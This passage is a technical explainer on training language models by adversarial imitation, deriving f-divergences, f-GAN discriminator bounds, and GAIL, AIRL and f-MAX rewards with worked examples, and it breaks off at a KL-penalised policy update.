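# Alignment as adversarial imitation: training language models by a min-max game over f-divergences

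## Imitating an expert as matching two distributions

Adversarial imitation trains a language model, called the policy, on examples of good responses. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's responses from those an expert wrote. The two models train in alternation. The policy learns to produce responses that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, and the discriminator then trains again on the policy's new output. The idea originated in image generation in 2014 and reached robot control in 2016. Most systems that apply it to large language models date from 2024 or later.

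The usual purpose is alignment, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, loosely define as getting an AI system to produce the outcomes its users intend or prefer, without side effects such as deception. The expert, typically a person but sometimes a stronger language model, seldom has one fixed answer to a question. Ten good doctors would explain a diagnosis in ten different ways, some more typical than others. The target of imitation is therefore a probability distribution over responses. The policy is also a distribution over responses, and training it to imitate the expert means making its distribution match the expert's.

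### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these choices:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

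Reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, has a standard description for processes of this kind. An agent in some state takes an action, a transition rule determines the next state, and a reward measures how good the outcome was. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) fits text generation into this scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward is missing because the process of writing doesn't include any measure of how good the result is.

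Text is unusually convenient because its transition rule is deterministic and fully known, whereas a robot has to move its arm (or run a simulator) to find out where a movement leads. A trainer can thus sample as many responses from the policy as the computing budget allows, without an expert. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, point out that because the learner can try out its own actions and see where they lead, aligning a model from demonstrations is not an offline problem, one in which the learner can only study old records, even though the demonstrations are fixed.

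A coarser description treats the entire response as a single action. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this is the usual choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. The prompt is the state, the finished response is the action, and the episode ends after one reward for the whole response.

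### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the expert wrote. The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the policy to give high probability to each token the expert wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In robotics, the same procedure is called behaviour cloning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces it to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964 and by Pomerleau in 1988. Pomerleau's ALVINN system learned to steer a vehicle by copying human drivers.

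Preference data differ from demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration is one courteous reply, while a preference pair adds a worse reply, roughly "just say you were busy", and a label recording which of the two a person preferred. A trainer can use many such pairs to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. This assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. The trainer then trains the policy to produce responses with higher scores.

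Preference pairs compare only the responses shown to the annotator, and when the same model wrote both, the choice between them can be close to arbitrary. Demonstrations contain only good responses, so SFT lacks the negative feedback that Lambert counts among the strengths of RLHF. Adversarial imitation uses the policy's current responses as negative examples to contrast with the expert's text. No one has to label them, but a response written by the policy isn't necessarily worse than the expert's.

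Many of the systems in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to turn rewards into changes in the policy, whatever the source of the reward. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and normalises their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the normalised scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token of a response receives that response's score, and the update makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point. Earlier methods needed a second large network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. If all the responses in a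 group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group.

### Measuring the mismatch

Suppose the prompt is "Can you come on Friday?" and only three responses are possible. Response A is "Yes, gladly", B is "Yes, probably" and C is "No, sorry". The expert gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The policy declines as often as the expert does, but when it accepts, it gives response A too often and B too rarely.

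The density ratio u compares the two distributions at each response by dividing the expert's probability by the policy's. It is 0.625 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. The policy gives a response too rarely if its ratio is above 1 and too often if it is below 1.

An f-divergence condenses these ratios into a single number. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to each ratio, and average the results using the second distribution's probabilities as weights:

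D_f(P||Q) = Σ Q(y) · f( P(y) / Q(y) )

Here P is the expert's distribution, Q is the policy's, and u is the ratio P/Q. When the distributions agree, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Because f is convex, the divergence is never negative. If f is also strictly convex at 1, as all the functions below are, the divergence is zero only when the distributions match exactly. Different choices of f give different measures, several of which statisticians were already using under their own names.

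| Divergence | f(u) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(expert \|\| policy) | u ln u | 0.320 |
| Reverse KL, KL(policy \|\| expert) | −ln u | 0.237 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ [u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2)] | 0.066 |
| Total variation | ½ \|u − 1\| | 0.300 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 1.013 |

The values are not on a common scale, so the smaller Jensen-Shannon figure is not meaningful. Conventions also vary between papers. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) omits the leading one half from the Jensen-Shannon function, which would double the figure in the table.

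Total variation is the easiest to interpret. For any reward that scores every response between 0 and 1, the policy's average reward can differ from the expert's by at most the total variation, here 0.3. A reward that gives 1 to "Yes, probably" and 0 to every other response reaches this limit, because the expert then averages 0.4 and the policy 0.1.

The two Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences both average the logarithm of a probability ratio, but they differ in whose responses they average over. Forward KL averages over the expert's responses, which gives 0.5 ln 0.625 + 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln 1. Response A contributes −0.235 and B contributes +0.555, so nearly all the penalty comes from the response that the policy neglects. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses. A then contributes +0.376 and B −0.139, so the penalty comes from the response that the policy overuses.

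Jensen-Shannon averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, here (0.65, 0.25, 0.1). It is symmetric and always finite. Chi-squared squares the deviation of the ratio from 1, so it can be dominated by a single response to which the model gives far too little probability. In this example, B contributes 0.9 of the total 1.013.

### Tokens, prefixes and whole responses

The same formula works for any pair of distributions. The literature on language models uses at least three different pairs, which are easy to confuse.

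We can first compare the expert and the policy on their next-token choices, treating each of the three responses as two tokens. Both start with "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1. They differ only after "Yes", where the expert continues with "gladly" with probability 5/9 and the policy does so with probability 8/9. The forward KL at that prefix is 0.355.

A comparison of prefixes also accounts for how often each situation arises. The state-action occupancy is the frequency with which a policy reaches a given prefix and then writes a given token, often with a discount that makes later tokens count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that if reward depends only on states and actions, a policy whose occupancy is close to the expert's will collect a similar long-term reward, whatever the reward function is.

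The third option is to match distributions over whole responses, as in the table above. Weighting the token-level gap of 0.355 by the 0.9 probability that the expert reaches "Yes" gives 0.320, which is the forward KL over whole responses. SFT therefore minimises forward KL between whole-response distributions, even though it works token by token. The forward KL between occupancies, counting both steps equally, is half as large, at 0.160, because the expert and the model disagree at only one of the two steps. Ke and colleagues prove that a divergence between average state-action distributions never exceeds the same divergence between whole trajectories, so a small mismatch in responses guarantees a small mismatch in occupancy.

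If the policy matched the expert perfectly, it would not matter whether we compared occupancies, next-token choices or whole responses. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) relies on a known result that equal occupancies imply equal next-token choices. In text, each prefix records everything that came before it, so equal choices at every reachable prefix also imply equal responses. When the match is only approximate, these comparisons can give different results, and it matters whose prefixes we average over. SFT uses only the expert's prefixes, but the policy has to continue its own when it generates text.

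Cundy and Ermon illustrate this with a chain that has one correct token at each of n steps. If the policy misses the correct token with probability ε at each step, it leaves the chain with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, or 63 percent for a 1 percent error rate over 100 tokens. Their conclusion that KL is a poor guide to how often generated text stays within the data seems too harsh in this simple case, because the forward KL is minus the logarithm of the probability of staying on the chain and so ranks policies correctly. Their stronger objection is that forward KL weights everything by its frequency in the data, so it does not constrain what the policy does after a wrong token, when it faces a prefix that no expert would have written. They prefer a version of chi-squared that compares the policy with an even mixture of policy and data, so that sequences the policy generates outside the data also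 count.

The comparison can also use only part of the information in a response. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reduces each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five topic proportions and the length. It then matches the expert's distribution over those numbers. This makes the comparison easy to inspect, but it cannot distinguish two responses that have the same eight numbers and different text.

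### Covering the expert's responses or settling on some of them

All the divergences in the table reach zero only when the policy's distribution matches the expert's. A policy that could match the expert exactly would end up the same whichever divergence its trainers picked. The choice matters only when the policy falls short, where it determines how the policy's distribution differs from the expert's.

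Ke and colleagues use the example of a driver who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. The learner's policy is a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, so it has only one peak. If the curve is centred between the expert's two peaks, or modes, it covers both, but the learner often hits the tree. If it is centred on one of them, the learner always turns the same way and misses half of what the expert does.

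To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the expert goes left, straight and right with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the learner has only two settings. The hesitant setting has probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), and the committed one has (0.9, 0.09, 0.01).

| Setting | Goes straight | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
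| Committed | 9% | 1.58 | 0.64 | 0.19 |

Forward KL favours the hesitant driver because it grows without limit as the policy's probability for something the expert does approaches zero, and the committed driver almost never turns right. This preference is called mass-covering. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a side effect in text, where a model that has to keep some probability on every training example also gives probability to sequences between them that nobody wrote. Reverse KL favours the committed driver because it grows large when the policy does things the expert hardly ever does, and it has no comparable penalty for leaving out part of the expert's repertoire. This preference is called mode-seeking. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) shows the same contrast in a standard statistics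 exercise, fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising forward KL gives a wide curve centred on the overall mean, while minimising reverse KL gives a narrow curve on one of the peaks.

There is less agreement on where Jensen-Shannon divergence falls. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) suggests that it can, in principle, be a more stable compromise between forward and reverse KL. Ke and colleagues group it with forward KL. In their experiments, policies trained with either of those divergences steered into the space between the modes, while policies trained with reverse KL settled on a single mode. The invented numbers slightly support their grouping. "Compromise" is probably a fair description of the formula, but it doesn't reliably predict what a particular policy will do.

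Mode-seeking is not always the safer failure, either. The driver needs only one good route, but a policy that always answered the question about Friday with "Yes, gladly" would lose the expert's habit of admitting doubt. The spread of answers to that question was part of what made the expert worth copying.

The driving example also overstates the problem for language models. A bell curve cannot have two peaks, but a language model assigns a separate probability to every token, so it can put half its weight on "gladly" and half on "probably". Language models still fall short of their experts, though seldom as badly as the driver does. Demonstrations are few, often one per prompt, and training stops before it reaches the optimum. Some distributions are impossible to match even in theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that discarding an ordinary language model's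 outputs that fail some simple yes-or-no check can leave a distribution that no model writing token by token can reproduce.

The divergences also differ in what a trainer needs to know to minimise them. In the Friday example the expert's probabilities were known, but in practice a trainer has only samples of the expert's writing. The trainer cannot practically estimate the probabilities by counting how often each response occurs, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Zeng and colleagues give for the Llama 3 model, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Forward KL avoids this problem because the only part of it that training can change is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's responses, which the trainer can compute from the policy. Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon also require the probability that the expert would have given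 to a response the policy wrote. A human expert cannot state that number, and the provider of a commercial model often does not disclose it. To minimise those divergences, a trainer has to estimate the density ratio from samples of the expert's and the policy's responses, and a discriminator can supply that estimate.

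## f-GAN: measuring a divergence with a discriminator

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed how to train a model from samples alone to reduce any chosen f-divergence. Their model, the generator, is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into an image, and it has the same role as the policy in text. The probability that such a generator gives to a particular image is hard to compute, so both halves of the density ratio were unknown, whereas with a language model only the expert's half is unknown.

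f-GAN is based on a way of estimating divergences from *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2008). The method searches over functions T that assign a number to each sample, and the divergence is the highest score that any such function can reach. In f-GAN, T is a neural network called the discriminator, and the generator trains against it.

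### A lower bound from tangent lines

A convex function never goes below its tangent lines. For example, the chi-squared function f(u) = (u − 1)² has slope 6 at u = 4, and its tangent there is the line 6u − 15. The line touches the curve at u = 4, where both equal 9, and lies below it everywhere else. At u = 2, the line is at −3 and the curve is at 1.

The convex conjugate of f, written f*, records how low each tangent sits. For a slope t,

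f*(t) = sup { ut − f(u) }

where "sup" means the largest value that the expression reaches or approaches as u varies. The tangent with slope t is then the line tu − f*(t), so in the example f*(6) = 15. Since the curve is never below its tangents,

f(u) ≥ t·u − f*(t)

for every u and t. The two sides are equal when t is the slope of f at u, which is f′(u).

The slope can differ from one response to the next. For each response y, choose a number T(y) as the slope, set u to the density ratio P(y)/Q(y), multiply both sides by Q(y), and add up over all responses. The left side becomes the divergence. On the right, Q(y) cancels the denominator of the ratio, which leaves

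D_f(P||Q) ≥ E_P[T(y)] − E_Q[f*(T(y))]

Here E_P is an average over the expert's responses and E_Q is an average over the policy's. A trainer can estimate both from samples, because neither average contains an unknown probability. The bound is exact when T(y) = f′(u) at every response. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (Shannon, 2020) gives the proof in this tangent-line form, which is equivalent to the more abstract duality argument that Nguyen and Nowozin used.

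In the Friday example, the density ratios were 0.625 for "Yes, gladly", 4 for "Yes, probably" and 1 for "No, sorry". The best T for chi-squared is 2(u − 1), which gives −0.75, 6 and 0. The expert's average of T is 2.025, and the policy's average of f*(T) is 1.0125. Their difference is also 1.0125, which equals the chi-squared divergence from the direct formula.

| Divergence | f(u) | f*(t) | Allowed range of T | Optimal T |
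|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u ln u | e^(t − 1) | any number | 1 + ln u |
| Reverse KL | −ln u | −1 − ln(−t) | below 0 | −1/u |
| Original GAN | u ln u − (u + 1) ln(u + 1) | −ln(1 − e^t) | below 0 | ln(u/(1 + u)) |
| Pearson chi-squared | (u − 1)² | t + t²/4 | any number | 2(u − 1) |

(Readers who check this against the f-GAN paper will find p in the denominator of its Pearson integral. With (u − 1)² as the function, the denominator should be q, as Shannon has it.)

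Some conjugates are infinite outside a certain range, so the discriminator needs a last layer that keeps T within that range. Every optimal T in the table rises with u, so a trainer can recover the density ratio from any of them. A response that scores above the value of T at u = 1 is more likely under the expert than under the policy.

### The original GAN as a special case

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, came two years before f-GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a discriminator D to output the probability that a sample came from the data and not from the generator. It maximises

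E_P[ln D(y)] + E_Q[ln(1 − D(y))]

which is the standard objective for a yes-or-no classifier. The generator tries to lower the same quantity. To get this from the general bound, set T = ln D in the GAN row of the table. Then f*(T) = −ln(1 − D), and the two expressions are identical.

The optimal discriminator follows from treating each response separately. It has to maximise P ln D + Q ln(1 − D), whose derivative, P/D − Q/(1 − D), is zero at

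D = P/(P + Q) = u/(1 + u)

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If a coin toss decides whether the expert or the policy answers, D is the probability that the expert wrote the answer we see. This probability is about 0.385 for "Yes, gladly", 0.8 for "Yes, probably" and 0.5 for "No, sorry".

The log-odds of the optimal discriminator, ln(D/(1 − D)), equal the logarithm of the density ratio. Arenz and Neumann (2020) note in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that estimating a ratio this way is easier than estimating both distributions and dividing, since the ratio is determined by the two distributions but isn't enough to recover them. The equality requires the discriminator to see equal numbers of demonstrations and policy responses. If a trainer shows it four policy responses for each demonstration, the optimal output for "Yes, probably" drops from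 0.8 to 0.5, although the density ratio is still 4. The trainer then has to reweight the samples or correct the log-odds.

Recent work on text still uses this formula. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) trains a discriminator to supply density ratios between two distributions over token sequences, and *Right in the Right Way* (2026) bases its language-model objective on the same optimal D.

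With the optimal discriminator, the GAN objective equals twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus ln 4. The constant appears because the GAN's function f is −ln 4 at u = 1, where a proper f-divergence requires 0. In the example, the objective comes to −1.255. Adding ln 4 gives 0.131, twice the Jensen-Shannon value of 0.066. Any other discriminator gives less:

| Discriminator | D for "gladly", "probably", "sorry" | Estimate of twice Jensen-Shannon |
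|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.385, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.131 |
| Too cautious | 0.45, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.074 |
| Reads only "Yes" or "No" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 | −0.260 |

The overconfident discriminator classifies responses as accurately as the optimal one, because its outputs fall on the same sides of one half. But its estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is negative, which the true divergence can never be. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a discriminator measures the divergence, because its probabilities also have to be right.

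### Training against a moving estimate

f-GAN trains the generator to reduce a lower bound on the divergence, and this bound could fall while the true divergence stays the same. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) therefore argues that an upper bound would be preferable, since ordinary optimisation could push it down safely. However, Shannon proves that when the discriminator is optimal, the lower bound and the divergence have the same gradient with respect to the generator's parameters, so a small enough step that lowers one also lowers the other.

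The example shows how small the steps have to be. If the optimal discriminator stays fixed and the policy moves one percentage point of probability from "Yes, gladly" to "Yes, probably", the discriminator's estimate falls from 0.1313 to 0.1201. The true value falls to 0.1205, so the estimate is still nearly right. But if the policy follows the same discriminator to the end, it will answer "Yes, probably" every time, because that response has the highest D. The estimate then falls to −0.859, while the true value rises to 0.549, about four times its starting value.

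Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this failure, in which a generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator collapses onto a few outputs. Their procedure alternates between k updates of the discriminator and one of the generator, and they used k = 1 because it took the least computation. They also proved that the generator's distribution converges to that of the data, assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the generator's probabilities can be adjusted directly. Real training can only adjust the weights of a network.

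### Where the estimate fails

A real discriminator is a network of limited size, so it may be unable to represent some differences. The discriminator in the table whose only input is "Yes" or "No" scores the policy as a perfect match, because the policy declines exactly as often as the expert does. Larger networks are limited too. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that a discriminator with p parameters cannot reliably distinguish a rich distribution from a fixed list of samples drawn from it, once the list is somewhat longer than p/ε², where ε is the gap in score that counts as a detection. A generator that only recited the list would therefore pass. More data for the discriminator does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

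A more powerful discriminator can instead overestimate the divergence, because it can memorise a finite set of demonstrations. Two long responses are rarely identical word for word, so a discriminator with enough capacity could output 1 for every demonstration and 0 for every response from the policy. The estimate would then be ln 2 (about 0.693), the largest possible Jensen-Shannon divergence, even if the expert and the policy had the same distribution. Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from any finite sample of it is ln 2, however large the sample. They also show that a limited discriminator's score on the sample is close to its score on the full distribution, given enough data for the discriminator's size. A trainer therefore has to use a discriminator that misses some differences to get an estimate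 that holds beyond the training set.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that their estimates approach the true KL divergence and density ratio as the samples accumulate. The family of functions T has to be rich enough to contain the true ratio but small enough to prevent overfitting. Their best rates of convergence also require the ratio to be smooth to an order higher than half the number of dimensions. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that means an order above 392, so the theorem offers little reassurance in practice. A simpler safeguard is to hold back some of the demonstrations and compare the discriminator's performance on them with its performance on the training set, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) suggests. With text, the risk is mainly that the discriminator memorises the expert's demonstrations, because the policy can always generate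 new responses.

The third difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. If two distributions barely overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly, and the divergence no longer reflects how close they are. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied generators whose outputs fill only a thin sheet in the space of all images. Real photographs probably lie close to another such sheet. Unless the sheets coincide over some region, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, however near the sheets are to each other. To test this, they trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the data), froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. It reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even at 25 epochs, when the pictures already looked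 very good.

A perfect discriminator is flat around the generator's outputs, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve. Arjovsky and Bottou found that better discriminators led to worse updates, which seems to contradict Shannon's result that the best discriminator gives the right gradient. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) resolves the conflict by explaining that where a strong discriminator gives a weak gradient, the divergence itself has a weak gradient.

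Goodfellow and colleagues had already met a mild form of the problem early in training, when the discriminator rejects nearly every generated sample. To address it, they trained the generator to maximise ln D instead of minimising ln(1 − D). At D = 0.01, this makes the gradient with respect to the discriminator's log-odds 99 times as large. The optimum is the same, but Shannon shows that the altered training approximately minimises a different divergence, a softened version of reverse KL. A generator that cannot match the data may therefore learn a different distribution than it would have under the original objective.

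Shannon argues that thin sheets are an avoidable defect of image generators, which the designer can remove by adding a little noise to the output. A language model doesn't need added noise, because it gives every token some probability. But the policy's distribution can still overlap too little with the expert's to be useful. Suppose the policy opens 99.9 percent of its responses with "Certainly!" and the expert does so 0.1 percent of the time. The first word alone then makes the Jensen-Shannon divergence at least 0.685, and the maximum is 0.693. Rewriting everything after that word could lower the divergence by at most 0.008, so the trainer would learn almost nothing about the quality of the answers until the opening changed.

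Jensen-Shannon at least stays finite, which is why *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* (2026) prefers it to KL in experiments on discrete data, where it tends to make training more stable. Trainers who want reverse KL can still use a hybrid that Shannon describes. The discriminator trains on the GAN objective, and the generator uses the resulting density ratio to reduce reverse KL. This avoids the very large discriminator updates that reverse KL produces when a real sample receives a very low ratio.

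### Convergence

Nowozin and colleagues simplified the GAN procedure so that each iteration draws one batch from the data and one from the generator, then updates both networks at once. They proved that this converges if it starts close enough to a saddle point, where neither network can improve its side of the game alone. Near that point, the objective must curve upwards in every direction of the generator's parameters and downwards in every direction of the discriminator's. Under these conditions, the squared length of the gradient shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step.

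This condition is hard to satisfy. In *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) showed that even in about the simplest GAN possible, with one-dimensional data and a linear generator and discriminator, the objective curves downwards in the generator's parameters as well as the discriminator's. They also proved local stability under other assumptions, for example that the generator can match the data exactly, so training may still settle when f-GAN's condition fails.

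Training can also fail to settle. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) gives an example in which every data point is 0, the generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope ψ. The game is in balance when both θ and ψ are 0. If θ starts above 0, the slope turns negative and pushes θ down. The slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots, and the same happens in reverse below 0. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant and the pair circles forever. With finite steps, simultaneous updates like those in f-GAN make the pair spiral outwards.

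Mescheder and colleagues show that penalising steep discriminators, or adding noise to the samples, restores convergence near the balance point. Newer objectives still need such measures. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) finds that its own loss circles in the same example unless it has a penalty. A balance point may not exist at all, and *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that some f-GAN games have none. The circling example depends on data concentrated at a single point of a continuous space, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models. But the overshooting behind it, where one network responds to an earlier state of the other, could occur in any game of this kind.

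### Comparing divergences on images

In the clearest experiment in *f-GAN*, Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of several, a problem small enough for them to compute the true divergences numerically. The estimates were 1 to 10 percent below the true minimum, as expected of a lower bound. The best curve under forward KL was centred on 1.01 with a standard deviation of 1.83, while the best under reverse KL was centred on 1.58 and narrower, with a standard deviation of 1.63. Training recovered both centres to within 0.03. Of the models trained on the five divergences in the test, the one trained on a given divergence always scored best on it.

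Nowozin and colleagues trained one model per divergence for an hour each on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and estimated how probable each model made unseen digits. Pearson chi-squared scored 429 and forward KL 416, ahead of Jensen-Shannon at 367, reverse KL at 319 and the original GAN at 305. Squared Hellinger, another f-divergence, scored −708. These scores are not a reliable ranking. The Jensen-Shannon objective differs from the original GAN's only by a constant, so the two should train identically, and the gap of 62 between them is probably noise. Nowozin and colleagues also saw scores vary by up to 50 between repeated runs and called the results not entirely conclusive.

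They then trained on 168,103 photographs of classrooms, using the original GAN objective, forward KL and squared Hellinger. All three produced equally realistic pictures, judging by eye from 16 samples each. Nowozin and colleagues note that the choice of divergence would make no difference if the generator were rich enough to match the data. A related reason, from Shannon's analysis, is that all smooth f-divergences between two distributions agree up to a constant factor when the distributions are already close. But 16 pictures could not have revealed whether one of the models had left out some kinds of classroom, which is the sort of difference we would expect the choice between forward and reverse KL to make.

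In these experiments, gradients could flow from the discriminator through the picture to the generator. Text doesn't allow this, because picking a token is a discrete choice. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) keeps f-GAN's objective for the discriminator but uses the discriminator's output as a reward for reinforcement learning.

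## GAIL, AIRL and f-MAX: turning the discriminator into a reward

Robot control posed much the same problem as text. A simulator computes the result of a robot's movement, but the learner usually can't pass gradients back through it, so the discriminator's output has to serve as a reward. Researchers arrived at this idea through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which takes an expert's behaviour and infers a reward that it maximises.

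### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

IRL has no unique answer. A reward that is equal for all actions explains any behaviour, because no alternative would score higher. In a less trivial case, if someone walks to a café by the shortest route, a reward for arriving explains the walk, and so does a reward that adds a point for each metre of progress and subtracts a point for each metre back.

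*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) builds on a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues. The theorem shows that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change the best policy, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. The policy stays the same because the additions along any path cancel except at the ends. Demonstrations alone therefore can't distinguish the original reward from its "shaped" versions.

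Maximum-entropy IRL removes some of the ambiguity by assuming that the expert maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how spread out the expert's choices are. When the whole response is a single action, the expert gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. For the question about Friday, the reward must be the logarithm of the expert's probability plus a constant: −0.693 for "Yes, gladly", −0.916 for "Yes, probably" and −2.303 for "No, sorry", each plus the same constant. The constant can differ between prompts, so these rewards can't be used to compare answers to different prompts.

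### From inverse reinforcement learning to GAIL

Many IRL methods were slow because they repeatedly guessed a reward, trained a policy on it by reinforcement learning, compared the result with the expert, and revised the guess. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned why a learner that only needs to imitate should recover the reward. They worked out which policy this procedure ends with and looked for a way to learn it directly.

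Their analysis uses costs, which are negative rewards, and a regulariser ψ that penalises some cost functions more than others. They proved that regularised IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces the policy that minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

Here H is the policy's entropy, and ρ_π and ρ_E are the state-action occupancies of the policy and the expert. The function ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, measures the mismatch between the occupancies. The proof shows that the cost found by IRL and the policy found by reinforcement learning together form a saddle point. A learner can therefore search for the saddle point directly by alternately improving the cost and the policy.

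The choice of ψ determines what kind of match the learner seeks. With no penalty, the policy has to match the expert's occupancy exactly, which is a bad target when the learner has only a few demonstrations because it rules out every action they don't contain. Earlier methods allowed only costs that were weighted sums of a few hand-picked features. They scaled to large problems but could miss whatever the features left out. Ho and Ermon chose a ψ that allows any negative cost and turns the mismatch into the GAN's classification objective. Their method, GAIL, therefore minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between occupancies, with an optional entropy bonus.

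In each round of GAIL, the policy first acts in the simulator. The discriminator then takes one gradient step towards separating the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's. Finally, the policy takes a reinforcement learning step of limited size, using the reward −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert produced a pair.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), introduced by Fu and colleagues, instead uses the log-odds ln D − ln(1 − D) as the reward. When the discriminator is optimal, this equals ln u, the log of the density ratio. Ghasemipour and colleagues then placed GAIL and AIRL in one family, f-MAX, which applies the f-GAN objective to occupancies and rewards the policy with f*(T). Within this family, AIRL minimises reverse KL.

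### Deriving the policy step

The f-GAN objective is E_P[T] − E_π[f*(T)], where P is the expert distribution and π is the policy. When the discriminator T is fixed, only the second term depends on the policy, so the policy lowers the objective by raising E_π[f*(T)]. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward f*(T(y)) for response y.

The optimal T is f′(u). Substituting it gives

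reward(u) = f*(f′(u)) = u f′(u) − f(u)

The derivative of this reward is f′(u) + u f″(u) − f′(u) = u f″(u). Because f is convex, f″ is never negative, so the reward rises with the density ratio for every f-divergence, and the choice of f affects only how steeply it rises.

| Divergence | Reward | Slope | "Yes, gladly" (u = 0.625) | "Yes, probably" (u = 4) | "No, sorry" (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
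| Reverse KL | ln u − 1 | 1/u | −1.470 | 0.386 | −1 |
| Original GAN | ln(1 + u) | 1/(1 + u) | 0.486 | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| Forward KL | u | 1 | 0.625 | 4 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | u² − 1 | 2u | −0.609 | 15 | 0 |

(The GAN's reward becomes ln(1 + u) − ln 2 if f is adjusted to be 0 at u = 1.)

All four rewards rank the three responses in the same order, but they differ at the extremes. As u approaches zero, the reverse KL reward falls without limit, while the others level off. It therefore heavily penalizes responses the expert would almost never give, which encourages mode-seeking. For large u, the forward KL and chi-squared rewards grow fast, which encourages mass-covering but also means that one response the policy gives too rarely can dominate an update.

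### How far one update should go

To keep the policy from collapsing onto "Yes, probably", a trainer can subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one. The best new policy is then

π_new ∝ π_old · e^(reward/β)

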